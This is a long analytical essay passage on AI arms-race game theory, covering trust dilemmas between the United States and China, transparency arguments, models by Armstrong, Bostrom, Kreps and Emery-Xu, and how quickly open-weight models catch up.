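In the first case, with equal states, joint racing is the only stable outcome if C is below 1.6. Roussel and colleagues call this "Preemption". Between 1.6 and 8.9, joint racing and joint pausing are both stable, so the result depends on trust. Above 8.9, each state would pause even if the other raced, which they call "Safe Harmony". In the last case, if C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard takes the opportunity to race, which they call "Subversion".

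The threshold of 1.6 is fairly low. A government that accepted the 15 per cent risk estimate and thought human extinction was even twice as bad as victory was good would be willing to pause alongside an equal rival. But there is a wide range in which two governments that both wanted to pause could end up racing because they did not trust each other.

These results partly support both sides of a disagreement about close contests. Roussel and colleagues write that the temptation to cut corners is greatest when states are neck and neck. An article in Lawfare, an American website on national security law, argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the contest is, because it keeps the existing balance of power. By the model's formulas, joint pausing becomes stable at a lower cost when the states are exactly equal than when one leads, but the range in which mistrust can start a race is also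 widest when they are equal.

The model's weakest premise is its definition of a pause. If both states pause, one of them still wins and gets superintelligence with no risk, which is closer to slow and perfectly safe development than to a ban. Under a lasting ban, neither state would get superintelligence, so some states that would pause in the model might refuse to accept one. The 15 per cent figure comes from surveys of AI researchers, not of the leaders who would decide. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence in October 2025.

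### Trading knowledge for restraint

In all the games so far, each state makes a single choice, whereas a real competition would last for years. *The IAEA Solution*, a 2022 model by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, follows two states over time as they make discoveries, some of which harm both. It examines a bargain in which the laggard gives up one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states with civilian nuclear power while checking that they are not building weapons.

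Stafford and Trager find that when the prize for coming first is large, such a bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. Suppose, to simplify, that coming first is worth 10, and that sharing would lose the leader 1 and gain the laggard 3. A laggard with a 40 per cent chance of winning expects to gain 4 from racing, which is more than it would gain from sharing, so it prefers to race. If its chance is 20 per cent, it expects to gain only 2 from racing and accepts the deal. The leader also benefits, because it loses 1 by sharing but would expect to lose 2 in a race. If the laggard's chance is only 5 per cent, the leader's expected loss from a race is 0.5, so it has no reason to share.

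A leader can persuade a rival to stay out of the race by sharing knowledge, even where offering money would fail. A leader that paid its rival could end the payments once the rival had fallen hopelessly behind, and the rival would expect this from the start. A rival that keeps receiving knowledge stays close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its word.

The bargain still requires the laggard to let the leader get the most powerful technology first. If that technology gave the leader a decisive advantage, the laggard could no longer enforce the bargain by threatening to resume racing, and the commitment problem would return. The bargain looks more promising if the final breakthrough would leave nuclear deterrence intact.

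### The historical record

The models show that self-interested states could choose restraint, but not that they often do. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) found no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They also note that the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors mainly regional powers, and that great powers have not accepted monitoring that invasive. The arrangement with the strongest precedent is a non-proliferation regime, in which the leading states keep the technology, agree on norms for its use and stop it from spreading.

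This record supports the pessimists but doesn't prove them right. Most past weapons endangered their makers mainly because an enemy might retaliate. The biological weapons that states banned in 1972 are a partial exception, since a disease can spread back to the country that released it. But the nuclear powers had another weapon of mass destruction to fall back on. Superintelligence would have no obvious substitute, so the case for expecting restraint depends heavily on leaders' fear of losing control of it.

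### Whether leaders believe in the danger

Roussel and colleagues think fear of AI is growing. They point to the March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems and attracted over 30,000 signatures. They also cite the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain that November, and the government AI safety institutes that followed. In a 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61 per cent of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future.

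Most of this evidence concerns scientists, the American public or governments that have since left office. For example, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to share safety test results with the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In September 2026, Rendall and colleagues report, Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They find little sign that his administration cares whether superintelligence would be aligned, that is, whether it would pursue the goals its makers intended. They also expect policymakers in general to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until there is concrete evidence of it.

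Leaders who thought superintelligence was impossible would not race to build it. It is more dangerous for leaders to believe in AI's power but doubt its risks. This combination may also be more natural, since governments can watch AI systems grow more useful every year but would see a catastrophic loss of control only after it had happened. Smaller accidents and failed safety tests could change leaders' minds sooner, if they hear about them and take them seriously.

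Even leaders who accept that the risk is real might take it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warns that officials could tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative was falling behind a rival. In the game, such officials consider defeat as bad as catastrophe, so they would hold back only if almost certain that the rival would too.

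### "AGI realism" and realism

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called the position he set out in *Situational Awareness* (2024) "AGI realism." He holds that superintelligence is a matter of national security and that the United States must lead in building it. States that have it, he writes, "will wield complete dominance over those who don't." He wants the United States to build a healthy lead, give up part of it for safety when necessary, and then use its strong position to set up an international safety regime.

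Aschenbrenner's "AGI realism" is a policy for one country rather than a theory of how states behave. Realist theory applies equally to every great power, whereas Aschenbrenner wants the United States to win, largely because he wants democracy to survive. His argument also depends on forecasts about how soon superintelligence will arrive and how much power it will give. Someone could accept realism and reject all of those forecasts. A Chinese strategist who accepted them could use the same reasoning to argue that China must win.

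Realism suggests an objection to Aschenbrenner's plan. If Waltz is right that states combine against any power that grows too strong, an American bid for dominance should provoke resistance. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner seems to assume China would let the United States reach superintelligence without starting a preventive war. Washington would then have to intimidate Beijing into accepting its safety rules, or disarm China without unacceptable losses. They also doubt that an American government would use its lead for safety, and warn that a monopoly could help a dictator take power inside the United States.

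An offensive realist might still support the race. But Mearsheimer's theory also implies that China has strong reason to prevent an American victory, so it gives no grounds for expecting the plan to work.

### Whether China is racing

Aschenbrenner's case is much stronger if China is already trying to build superintelligence first. Writing in October 2026, Rendall and colleagues think it is far from clear that the United States and China are in such a race. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and China does not appear, at least in public, to be talking or acting as if it wants to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that "US-associated actors" created and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies,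 which benefit from policies meant to win a race.

American policy has not been consistent with a race either. The government has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, for instance by allowing Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A country in an all-out race would be unlikely to sell advanced chips to its rival.

Other evidence points toward racing. China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, has presented a plan for reaching superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues note that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, used this plan to argue against a moratorium. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an NBC News report of October 2025 on growing Chinese talk of superintelligence.

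None of this proves that the Chinese state is racing for superintelligence. A country can try to lead in AI to strengthen its economy and army without expecting to build a system that overpowers everyone else, and a company's plan is not necessarily its government's. But the same caution should apply to the United States, where private companies also do most of the work, so anyone who counts OpenAI's ambitions as evidence of an American race should treat Alibaba's the same way for China. A lack of public signs is also weak evidence against secret plans, although a project that needed huge data centres would be hard to hide completely.

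On balance, the evidence shows intense competition in AI but does not prove that the Chinese state is racing to build superintelligence. In a trust dilemma, that uncertainty can itself do harm. In the two-version game, an American government 85 per cent sure of Chinese restraint would hold back, but it would race if exaggerated warnings lowered its confidence to 70 per cent. China's leaders would then have good reason to race too, even if they had not planned to.

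## The argument for pushing transparency because the stakes are high

If exaggerated warnings can push two wary governments into a race, accurate information might help keep them out of one. On this view, people who think a treaty is unlikely should push for openness instead. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The United States and China will probably not agree to large-scale limits on AI.
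2. Uncontrolled competition to build advanced AI could end in catastrophe.
3. Transparency lowers that risk even without a treaty.
4. Governments, companies and researchers should therefore push transparency as far as possible.

Many non-realists also accept that large-scale cooperation is unlikely. Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, describes cooperation on AI as "near impossible", citing rapid geopolitical change, weak institutions and the imbalance between governments and companies. It suggests that a lasting system of governance may emerge only in response to a crisis, once doing nothing is clearly worse than coordinating.

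Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, defends the premise about catastrophe in a chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection. He argues that developers will cut corners because AI is hard to make safe and being first brings rewards. As of 2025, the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allowed the company to relax its safeguards if competitors relaxed theirs.

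The claim that transparency helps without a treaty is easier to dispute, and the conclusion also assumes that if some openness is good, more is better.

### Who comes close to holding it

Neither the abstract of Tinnirello's chapter nor Pavuna's review of *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security* gives any reason to credit him with this argument, though he combined offensive realism with a warning about superintelligence. The abstract mentions only calls for AI that has good values and benefits humanity, and the review reports his fear of an arms spiral but no proposal about openness. Pavuna does note that several chapters in the book call for a global body with the power to regulate AI and enforce its rules, but realists start from the premise that no such authority exists.

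In *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013, last revised 2016), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Brian Tomasik expected governments eventually to take over the most advanced AI projects from private companies. He feared that hostility between governments would lead them to take more risks. His suggestions included better verification, stronger treaties and institutions, research on the causes of arms races, more trade, and less nationalism. He wrote that there would be no point in racing if neither Americans nor Chinese cared which country won. He thought the best hope might be some form of world government.

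Tomasik does not argue for maximal transparency. He questions whether people should talk publicly about an AI arms race at all, because a friend warned him that this might lead governments to start one sooner. He quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who asked cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, whether their government might prevent the creation of dangerous AI. They agreed that it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first.

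Tomasik nevertheless judged that publicity was "not too risky," because films had already made the idea of very powerful AI familiar, and because governments cannot design ways to verify limits on a technology they do not understand. He also thought that governments would have time to negotiate and be less likely to panic if they considered the problem decades in advance. That last reason is weaker now, since governments may no longer have decades. But the original worry is weaker too, because an American president now declares that whoever wins AI wins, and one more essay about the race is unlikely to give anyone the idea. Disclosing particular technical facts is now the greater danger.

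### Kreps on the danger of ambiguity

The American political scientist Sarah Kreps makes a fuller case for openness without a treaty in her chapter of the RAND collection. She thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, which she calls the "pre-AGI zone." During it, governments know that powerful AI may be coming, but they don't know how far their rivals have got or what would provoke them. She thinks this uncertainty worsens the security dilemma. Kreps compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and went through crises over Korea, Berlin and Cuba.

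Kreps argues that AI makes the problem worse in two ways. Much of the progress lies in data, private code and computing clusters, which outsiders cannot easily assess. Companies also lead the work on their own timetables, so a rival state could mistake a commercial decision for government policy.

Her remedy is fairly modest. She assumes a "moderate level of transparency", in which governments and competing companies can see how well systems perform on tests and roughly how much computing went into them. Developers can keep their designs and training data secret, and they do not have to admit inspectors or release their models. Later in the chapter, she welcomes the Trump administration's support for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because outsiders can examine them. This fits awkwardly with her earlier definition. Still, she supports disclosing capabilities much more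 clearly than she supports maximum transparency of every kind.

Kreps also wants AGI to arrive quickly, so that the ambiguous period is short. This part of her case is weaker. In Powell's model, a sudden shift in power can cause a war that a gradual one would not, and seeing the shift clearly would not make a rising state's promises more believable. Kreps hopes AGI will then help leaders avoid crises by simulating how rivals would react to a threat or a blockade, but those simulations would become available only after the period she considers most dangerous.

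Her case for speed also depends on her forecast that AGI is 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicted in the same collection that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is roughly right, the ambiguous period is already short, and hurrying would mainly leave less time for safety work. Her case for making progress visible does not depend on her case for speed and would become more urgent if AGI were close.

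### How openness could help without a treaty

A government may race, or even attack, because it overestimates its rival's progress. Transparency could correct that estimate. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, warns that if the United States or China believed the other was on the verge of superintelligence, it might fear economic, technological and military subjugation. The staged plan in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes disclosure partly so that states do not mistake rapid progress in AI for a sign of coming aggression.

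Better information could greatly reduce false alarms. In the earlier example of 1,000 AI projects, an intelligence service raised 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, because it misjudged 10 per cent of the harmless projects. If published test results and computing figures cut this error rate to 2 per cent, the service would raise only 19 false alarms, and the share of its alarms that were false would fall from about two-thirds to about 30 per cent. But this benefit depends on the rival being weaker than people think, because accurate figures will be alarming if the rival is stronger.

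**Signalling peaceful aims.** Openness can also be evidence that a state is not racing, if a racing state would be less willing to be open. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that China is holding back, and China then publishes an account of how its largest data centres use their chips. If China would publish such an account 80 per cent of the time when holding back but only 20 per cent when racing, Washington should raise its estimate to about 86 per cent. That is above the 78 per cent it needed to hold back in the earlier two-version game, so it would hold back too.

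If China could easily fake the account, and would do so 70 per cent of the time when racing, Washington's estimate should rise only to about 63 per cent, and Washington would then race. Figures that outsiders can check against satellite images or electricity use are therefore much more reassuring than a government's description of its own intentions.

A country may benefit from sharing safety methods with rivals, because an accident in a rival's laboratory could harm it too. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) gives several reasons why rivals cooperate on strategic technology. Some risks are too large for one state to manage, and some projects, such as the ITER fusion reactor, are too expensive for one state to fund. The leader in a technology may also share it unilaterally when this serves its own interests. For example, an American laboratory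 could publish a way to keep AI systems under control without needing China to promise anything in return.

Nick Bostrom argued that an arms race would stop competing teams from sharing ideas about controlling AI. Tomasik replied that the teams would not share ideas about making AI more powerful either, so secrecy would make them slower as well as less safe. He could not tell which effect was larger. This is another reason to favour sharing methods that only prevent accidents.

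Safer racing could also make states more willing to race. In the two-version game, cutting the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 5 per cent raises each state's payoff when both race from 0.8 to 1.4. But it also makes racing alone better than joint restraint, so two states that would have held back for a payoff of 4 each now race. The shared method therefore helps only if the states were going to race anyway, and otherwise it does harm. It is consistent, then, to believe that cooperation is unlikely and to expect the method to help.

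Transparency can expose dangerous projects to critics at home, as Brundage's complaint about corner-cutting shows. He used system cards, the reports that AI companies publish with new models, to show that outside testers now typically get a few days to a few weeks with a model. Two years earlier, companies had sometimes held finished models back for many months. He grants that better testing procedures explain part of the change. Without the published reports, the change would have been much harder for outsiders to notice, and legislators, investors and employees would have had less reason to ask about it.

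Critics in China would find it riskier to use such information against a project that the government supported. And American critics will not always ask for caution. If a disclosure showed that a Chinese company had caught up, Congress might demand faster work and fewer tests.

**Preparing for later verification.** States may one day want to check each other's AI projects, even if they refuse to now. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes starting by tracking chips and research and developing verification methods. Disclosures between two countries would then provide standard reporting formats that others could adopt, before states moved on to verified limits.

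Starting early matters because some evidence can't be recreated later, such as the data and snapshots that inspectors would need to repeat part of a training run. A developer could keep these files secret and publish only a digital fingerprint of each one, a short code that changes if the file changes. Years later, inspectors could use the fingerprints to check that nobody had altered the records, though they would still need to test whether the records were true to begin with. This would be especially valuable if Chatham House is right that lasting rules will come only after a crisis, when governments would have little time to design them.

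This benefit depends on some chance of an agreement, so the argument for transparency works better if cooperation is merely unlikely, as its first premise states, than if it is impossible. Suppose that verified limits would cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, and that preparation would raise the chance of agreeing on them from 10 to 15 per cent. Preparation would then cut the risk by half a percentage point.

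### From high stakes to maximal openness

Openness may be justified even if it reduces the risk of catastrophe only slightly. If a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm and openness does 5, openness breaks even when it cuts the risk by half a percentage point. Only the ratio matters, so if the catastrophe were ten times worse, a cut of one-twentieth of a percentage point would be enough. People who worry about human extinction therefore find it easy to accept lost profits, embarrassment or a smaller lead for the sake of openness.

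This calculation assumes that openness only lowers the risk. Openness might also raise it, for instance by showing a rival that the race is close. Let r be the amount by which openness lowers the chance of catastrophe, h the amount by which it raises that chance in other ways, L the loss from a catastrophe and c the cost of openness. The net benefit is then

(r − h) × L − c

| Openness lowers the risk by (r) | Openness raises the risk by (h) | Net benefit if L is 1,000 | Net benefit if L is 10,000 |
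|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| 1 point | 0 | 5 | 95 |
| 1 point | 0.8 points | −3 | 15 |
| 1 point | 1.5 points | −10 | −55 |

Higher stakes make the ordinary cost of 5 less important. In the third row, where openness slightly lowers the risk on balance, they turn openness from a bad choice into a good one. In the last row, where openness raises the risk on balance, they make a bad choice much worse. Pointing to the size of the possible catastrophe therefore answers a company that objects to losing trade secrets, but not a critic who thinks the disclosure itself is dangerous. Someone has to estimate r and h, and nobody can do this precisely.

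Uncertainty about whether a disclosure would lower the risk does not by itself justify secrecy. If there is a 60 per cent chance that it lowers the risk by 1 point and a 40 per cent chance that it raises the risk by 1 point, it lowers the risk by 0.2 points on average. That reduction is worth 20 when L is 10,000, which exceeds the disclosure's cost of 5, but only 2 when L is 1,000. If the bad outcome would raise the risk by 2 points instead, the disclosure raises the risk by 0.2 points on average, and higher stakes strengthen the case against it.

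An uncertain disclosure is more attractive if a government can stop it. Suppose that a policy is equally likely to lower or raise the risk by 1 point over ten years, with the effect spread evenly. If nobody can reverse the policy, the average effect is zero. If a government can tell after one year whether the policy is harmful, and stops it if so, the risk either falls by the full 1 point or rises by only 0.1. The average is then a reduction of 0.45 points. In practice a year would rarely be enough to tell, since catastrophes are rare, and officials would have to watch for signs such as a rival speeding up. Even so, the value of being able to stop favours starting with regular reports, which a government can discontinue, over releasing weights, which nobody can recall.

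Even if some openness is better than secrecy, it also doesn't follow that as much openness as possible is best. Suppose that publishing test results would lower the risk by 0.9 points on balance, and publishing safety methods would lower it by another 0.3, but releasing weights would raise it by 0.6. Doing all three would lower the risk by 0.6 points, so maximal openness is better than complete secrecy. But keeping the weights private and publishing the rest would lower it by 1.2 points, twice as much. High stakes make it equally important to find disclosures that reduce the risk and to leave out those that increase it.

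### Who could go first

Realists can object that a government unwilling to accept limits on AI will be just as unwilling to open up its research. Kreps partly agrees, writing that the opacity of AI "raises a genuine prisoner's dilemma", because a state that opens up while its rival stays secretive may put itself at a disadvantage. China might think secrecy would give it an advantage in a crisis, while democracies might publish test results to signal restraint or win allies. She answers that states can open up in small, verifiable steps, and that even rivals want to avoid a catastrophic misunderstanding.

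This argument is reasonable for disclosures that expose little. A state that reports an accident keeps all its systems, whereas one that accepts a cap on training may fall behind, so a state could refuse the cap and still report accidents. Openness may also be less of a disadvantage than it looks. Brundage thinks that leading AI companies are far from ready to stop skilled government hackers from stealing their work. If so, secrecy may hide some research from independent scientists more effectively than from Chinese intelligence. But publishing everything would still help a rival, because stealing takes time and may fail.

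Even if a government is reluctant, researchers could still publish safety methods and companies could still report test results. Vaynman and Volpe, in their chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection, propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would set standards for making military AI visibly different from civilian AI. They argue that companies would have commercial reasons to join, such as charging governments higher prices and selling in markets closed to non-members. If such rewards can get companies to adopt common standards, they might also get companies to disclose more.

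But companies also compete, and one that publishes its failures may lose customers to one that does not. A legislature can reduce this problem by requiring the same disclosures from every company in its market. It has much less influence over foreign companies that sell elsewhere, and it may exempt military projects, which rivals fear most.

Leaving the decision to individual researchers and laboratories also risks the unilateralist's curse, which Tomasik mentions. When many people can each release a piece of information, it gets out if even one of them misjudges the danger. If ten laboratories make the same dangerous discovery, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to publish, the chance that at least one publishes is about 65 per cent. Laboratories therefore need some way to consult each other before disclosing anything they cannot take back.

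Governments can also stop companies from publishing by classifying their research or taking over their projects. If Tomasik is right that governments will eventually control the most advanced AI, voluntary disclosure by companies could end just as the systems become most dangerous. Disclosure required by law might last longer, but only if the law also covers the government's own projects.

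## When more information makes a race more dangerous

A government that finds a rival close behind may decide it no longer has time for careful testing, so letting rivals see each other's progress may not calm them as Kreps expects. Two formal models of technology races support this worry, which is the best argument against disclosing capabilities. Publishing research and releasing model weights create a further problem because they give a rival part of the leader's work as well as news of it.

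### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, which is equally likely to take any value from 0 to a maximum, µ. The team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's s is also the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. A winner with s = 0.7 therefore has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

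A team gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the level of enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Capabilities range from 0 to a maximum, µ, which determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which matters a lot if µ is 0.5 and very little if it is 10.

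Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations. Either the teams know no capabilities, even their own, or each knows only its own, or all of them know everyone's. In each situation they look for the stable outcome, or equilibrium. For two teams, with e at 1 and µ at 2, their formulas give these results:

| What each team knows | Winner's safety (never above 1) | Risk of disaster if capabilities are 1.6 and 1.4 | Risk if they are 1.6 and 0.4 | Average risk over all pairs |
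|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | µ ÷ 2e | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | Own capability ÷ (1 + e) | 20% | 20% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | Lead over the rival ÷ e | 80% | 0% | 42% |

A team that knows neither team's capability has an even chance of winning if both choose the same level of safety. If it lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by half a percentage point, but it also takes on an extra percentage point of risk in the half of cases it would have won anyway. The gain never exceeds the loss from the added risk, so both teams keep full precautions.

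A team that knows only its own capability acts more safely the stronger it is. At a capability of 1.6, it has an 80 per cent chance of being ahead, so it has a lot to lose from an accident and sets its safety at 0.8. At 0.4, it is probably behind and sets its safety at only 0.2. But weak teams seldom win, so the danger comes mainly from races in which both teams are weak.

When both capabilities are public, the result depends on the gap between them. Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.6 and sets its safety at 0.5, so it scores 1.1. A laggard with a capability of 1.4 can beat that score by setting its own safety just below 0.3. It would then have almost a 30 per cent chance of success, whereas it gets nothing if the leader wins. To stay ahead, the leader has to keep cutting its safety until it reaches 0.2. The leader then scores 1.4, and the laggard would have to drop every precaution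 to beat it, which would make disaster certain. If the laggard's capability is only 0.4, neither side has a reason to race, because the leader scores 0.6 with full precautions and the laggard could not match that with none.

Armstrong and colleagues say that information increases the danger, but they acknowledge exceptions in their own formulas. If e is 0.5 and µ is 1, the average risk is 56 per cent when each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent when both capabilities are revealed. With these values, a lead of 0.5 is enough for the leader to take full precautions, provided that both teams can see it. If µ is 2 instead, revealing both capabilities raises the risk from 19 to 23 per cent. The number of teams can also matter more than what they know. With five teams, e at 1 and µ at 2, the average risk is 60 per cent when they know nothing and about 67 per cent whether they know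 only their own capability or everyone's.

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers knew almost nothing about capabilities, since nobody could tell how hard AI was or which approach would work. That no longer describes companies well, because they compare their AI systems on public tests every few weeks. The practical choice now is between each developer knowing mainly its own position and all of them knowing everyone's, and neither is always safer in the 2013 model.

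### When luck can decide the race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, object that research is never so predictable that the higher score is certain to win. They keep most of the earlier model, with two states instead of several teams, but let the weaker state win by luck. If d is a state's lead in score, its chance of winning is

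1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × d))

where exp is the exponential function and m is what they call decisiveness. This is different from a decisive advantage, because it concerns how reliably the leading state wins the race, whatever it can do afterwards. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning if m is 1, 77 per cent if m is 6 and 98 per cent if m is 20.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting safety is more likely to benefit a state. As decisiveness (m) approaches zero, cutting safety gains a state almost nothing, so both states take full precautions whether or not they know each other's capabilities. States that know nothing about either side's capabilities are always at least as safe as states that know only their own.

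Whether public knowledge is safer than private knowledge depends on m. With enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues calculate that the two are equally risky when m is 6. The race is safer with both capabilities public if m is lower, and with each state knowing only its own if m is higher. Even in the limit, where the higher score always wins, public knowledge is riskier only if capabilities vary widely enough for the given level of enmity. In the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, with enmity at 0.5, µ must be above about 1.67.

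When states learn where they stand in the race, they compete less if they are far apart but cut safety to get ahead if they are close. The incentive to cut safety weakens quickly when luck matters more, because a small cut no longer wins the race. A state that knows only that it is weak has less reason to change its behaviour, since it was already gambling on luck or on a weak rival.

The model therefore supports disclosing capabilities early in a technology's development and keeping them private near the end. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, scientists' estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly accurately when they would have a bomb. They spent much more on speed, and in 1945 they went ahead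 with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller and some colleagues still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere.

It is hard to say where AI falls on this scale. A race to build AGI would be decisive if progress mainly required more chips and refinements of known methods, but much less decisive if progress required new ideas. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned in 2023 against hype about human-level AI, which they said experts considered decades away. If Brundage's forecast for the end of 2027 is right, the race is much nearer its final stage than that, and disclosing capabilities is more dangerous at the same time as Kreps's case for it is most urgent.

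Two extensions make the outlook worse. If the loser's system can also cause a disaster, each state gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions and takes fewer. With enmity at 0.9 and both states contributing equally to the overall risk, precautions can fall to 55 per cent of their earlier level when neither state knows either side's capabilities. This version is closer to AI, where several companies test powerful systems at the same time. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that even a state that cares a great deal about disasters lowers its safety when its rival cares less.

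A wide gap may not always be safe either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite work by Eoghan Stafford and others in which a wider gap raises the risk when enmity is high.

### What four historical races show

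Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with four cases:

| | Rivals close together | Rivals far apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities private** | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | Long-range missile race of the 1950s: high risk |
| **Capabilities public** | Space race: high risk | Nuclear non-proliferation treaty: low risk |

The space race fits the model best. President Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme a low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States launched its own satellite in January 1958. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear bombs in secret without prompting its rivals to do the same. Under the non-proliferation treaty, countries such as Argentina and Brazil could see how far behind they were and chose not to race.

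The missile case is less convincing. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were producing missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. In 1961 the Americans learned that the Soviet Union had four missiles to their 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented a dangerous race. But the United States had over 1,000 missiles by 1965, so learning that it was ahead did not stop it from building more. The other three cases also have competing explanations, such as South Africa's fear of international isolation. The four cases show that the model's mechanisms are plausible, but they were chosen as illustrations and cannot show how often those mechanisms operate.

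### Openness that changes who is ahead

In both models, information reveals the gap between rivals but doesn't change it. Publishing research can also narrow the gap. In the two-team example with public capabilities, the risk is zero when the leader's capability is 1.6 and the laggard's is 0.4. If the leader publishes methods that bring the laggard up to 1.4, the risk rises to 80 per cent.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom therefore judges each form of openness separately. He worries most about openness in source code and scientific findings. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front when someone is about to build superintelligence. In such a close race, the leader can't pause without risking its lead. If it took six months to install and test a control method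 after the rest of its system worked, a less careful rival might overtake it. It would face the same risk if a safe system ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

Publishing code and findings also has benefits, since it spreads useful technology and makes a small group less likely to monopolise superintelligence. Bostrom points out that the drawbacks depend on timing, because findings published long before superintelligence would probably have spread by then anyway. A developer could publish early and stop later, which raises the commitment problem again. Its rivals would know it could stop, so its early openness would not be a credible promise to share the benefits of superintelligence.

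Bostrom considers openness about safety methods clearly good, as long as it does not reveal too much else. Developers can fool themselves about a system's safety more easily than about its abilities, because they get more objective feedback on abilities. Outside criticism should therefore improve safety work more than it speeds up the race.

In his account, openness about capabilities helps societies prepare and shows where safety work is most needed, but it may intensify competition, and it helps governments identify which projects to take over. He does not think government control is necessarily bad, since the result depends on who would otherwise control the system.

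He generally welcomes openness about goals, meaning what a project intends to do with advanced AI and who supervises it. A competitor that expects to benefit from a rival's success has less reason to cut corners. In the Armstrong model, this would lower e. If e fell from 1 to 0.5 in the close race between 1.6 and 1.4, the risk with public capabilities would fall from 80 to 60 per cent. This works only if the stated goals are reassuring and rivals believe they are sincere. A government that openly sought dominance would raise e.

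### How soon rivals catch up

A simpler realist objection to publishing research is that it lets a rival benefit without giving anything in return. The leading country has the most to give away, and it cannot withhold a published method from the country it fears most. How much this matters depends partly on how long the leader could have kept its advantage by keeping the research secret.

Open-weight models give a rough measure, because anyone with enough chips can use them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, up from its earlier estimate of three. The lag is longer for some abilities. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities, based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

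These estimates depend heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a four-month lag on public tests could really be nearly eight months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but GLM-5.2 scored only 51 on an index where the best closed model scored 60.

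The lag does not show how much published research helped the followers. They may have used published ideas, made the same discoveries themselves, or trained their models on closed models' answers. Since the leading companies kept their weights secret and others still caught up within months, publishing less might not extend their lead much. But releasing the weights of the best closed model would cut the lag to almost nothing for anyone able to run it. The objection also applies in both directions, since American companies and the American government can use the weights that Z.ai releases.

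In Bostrom's example, the leader needs six months to make its system safe. It could pause that long and still be slightly ahead if its lead were almost eight months, but not if it were four. A few months of secrecy could therefore be valuable, but only if the leader used them for safety work. Brundage's evidence about shorter testing periods gives some reason to doubt that it would.

### What the two models leave out

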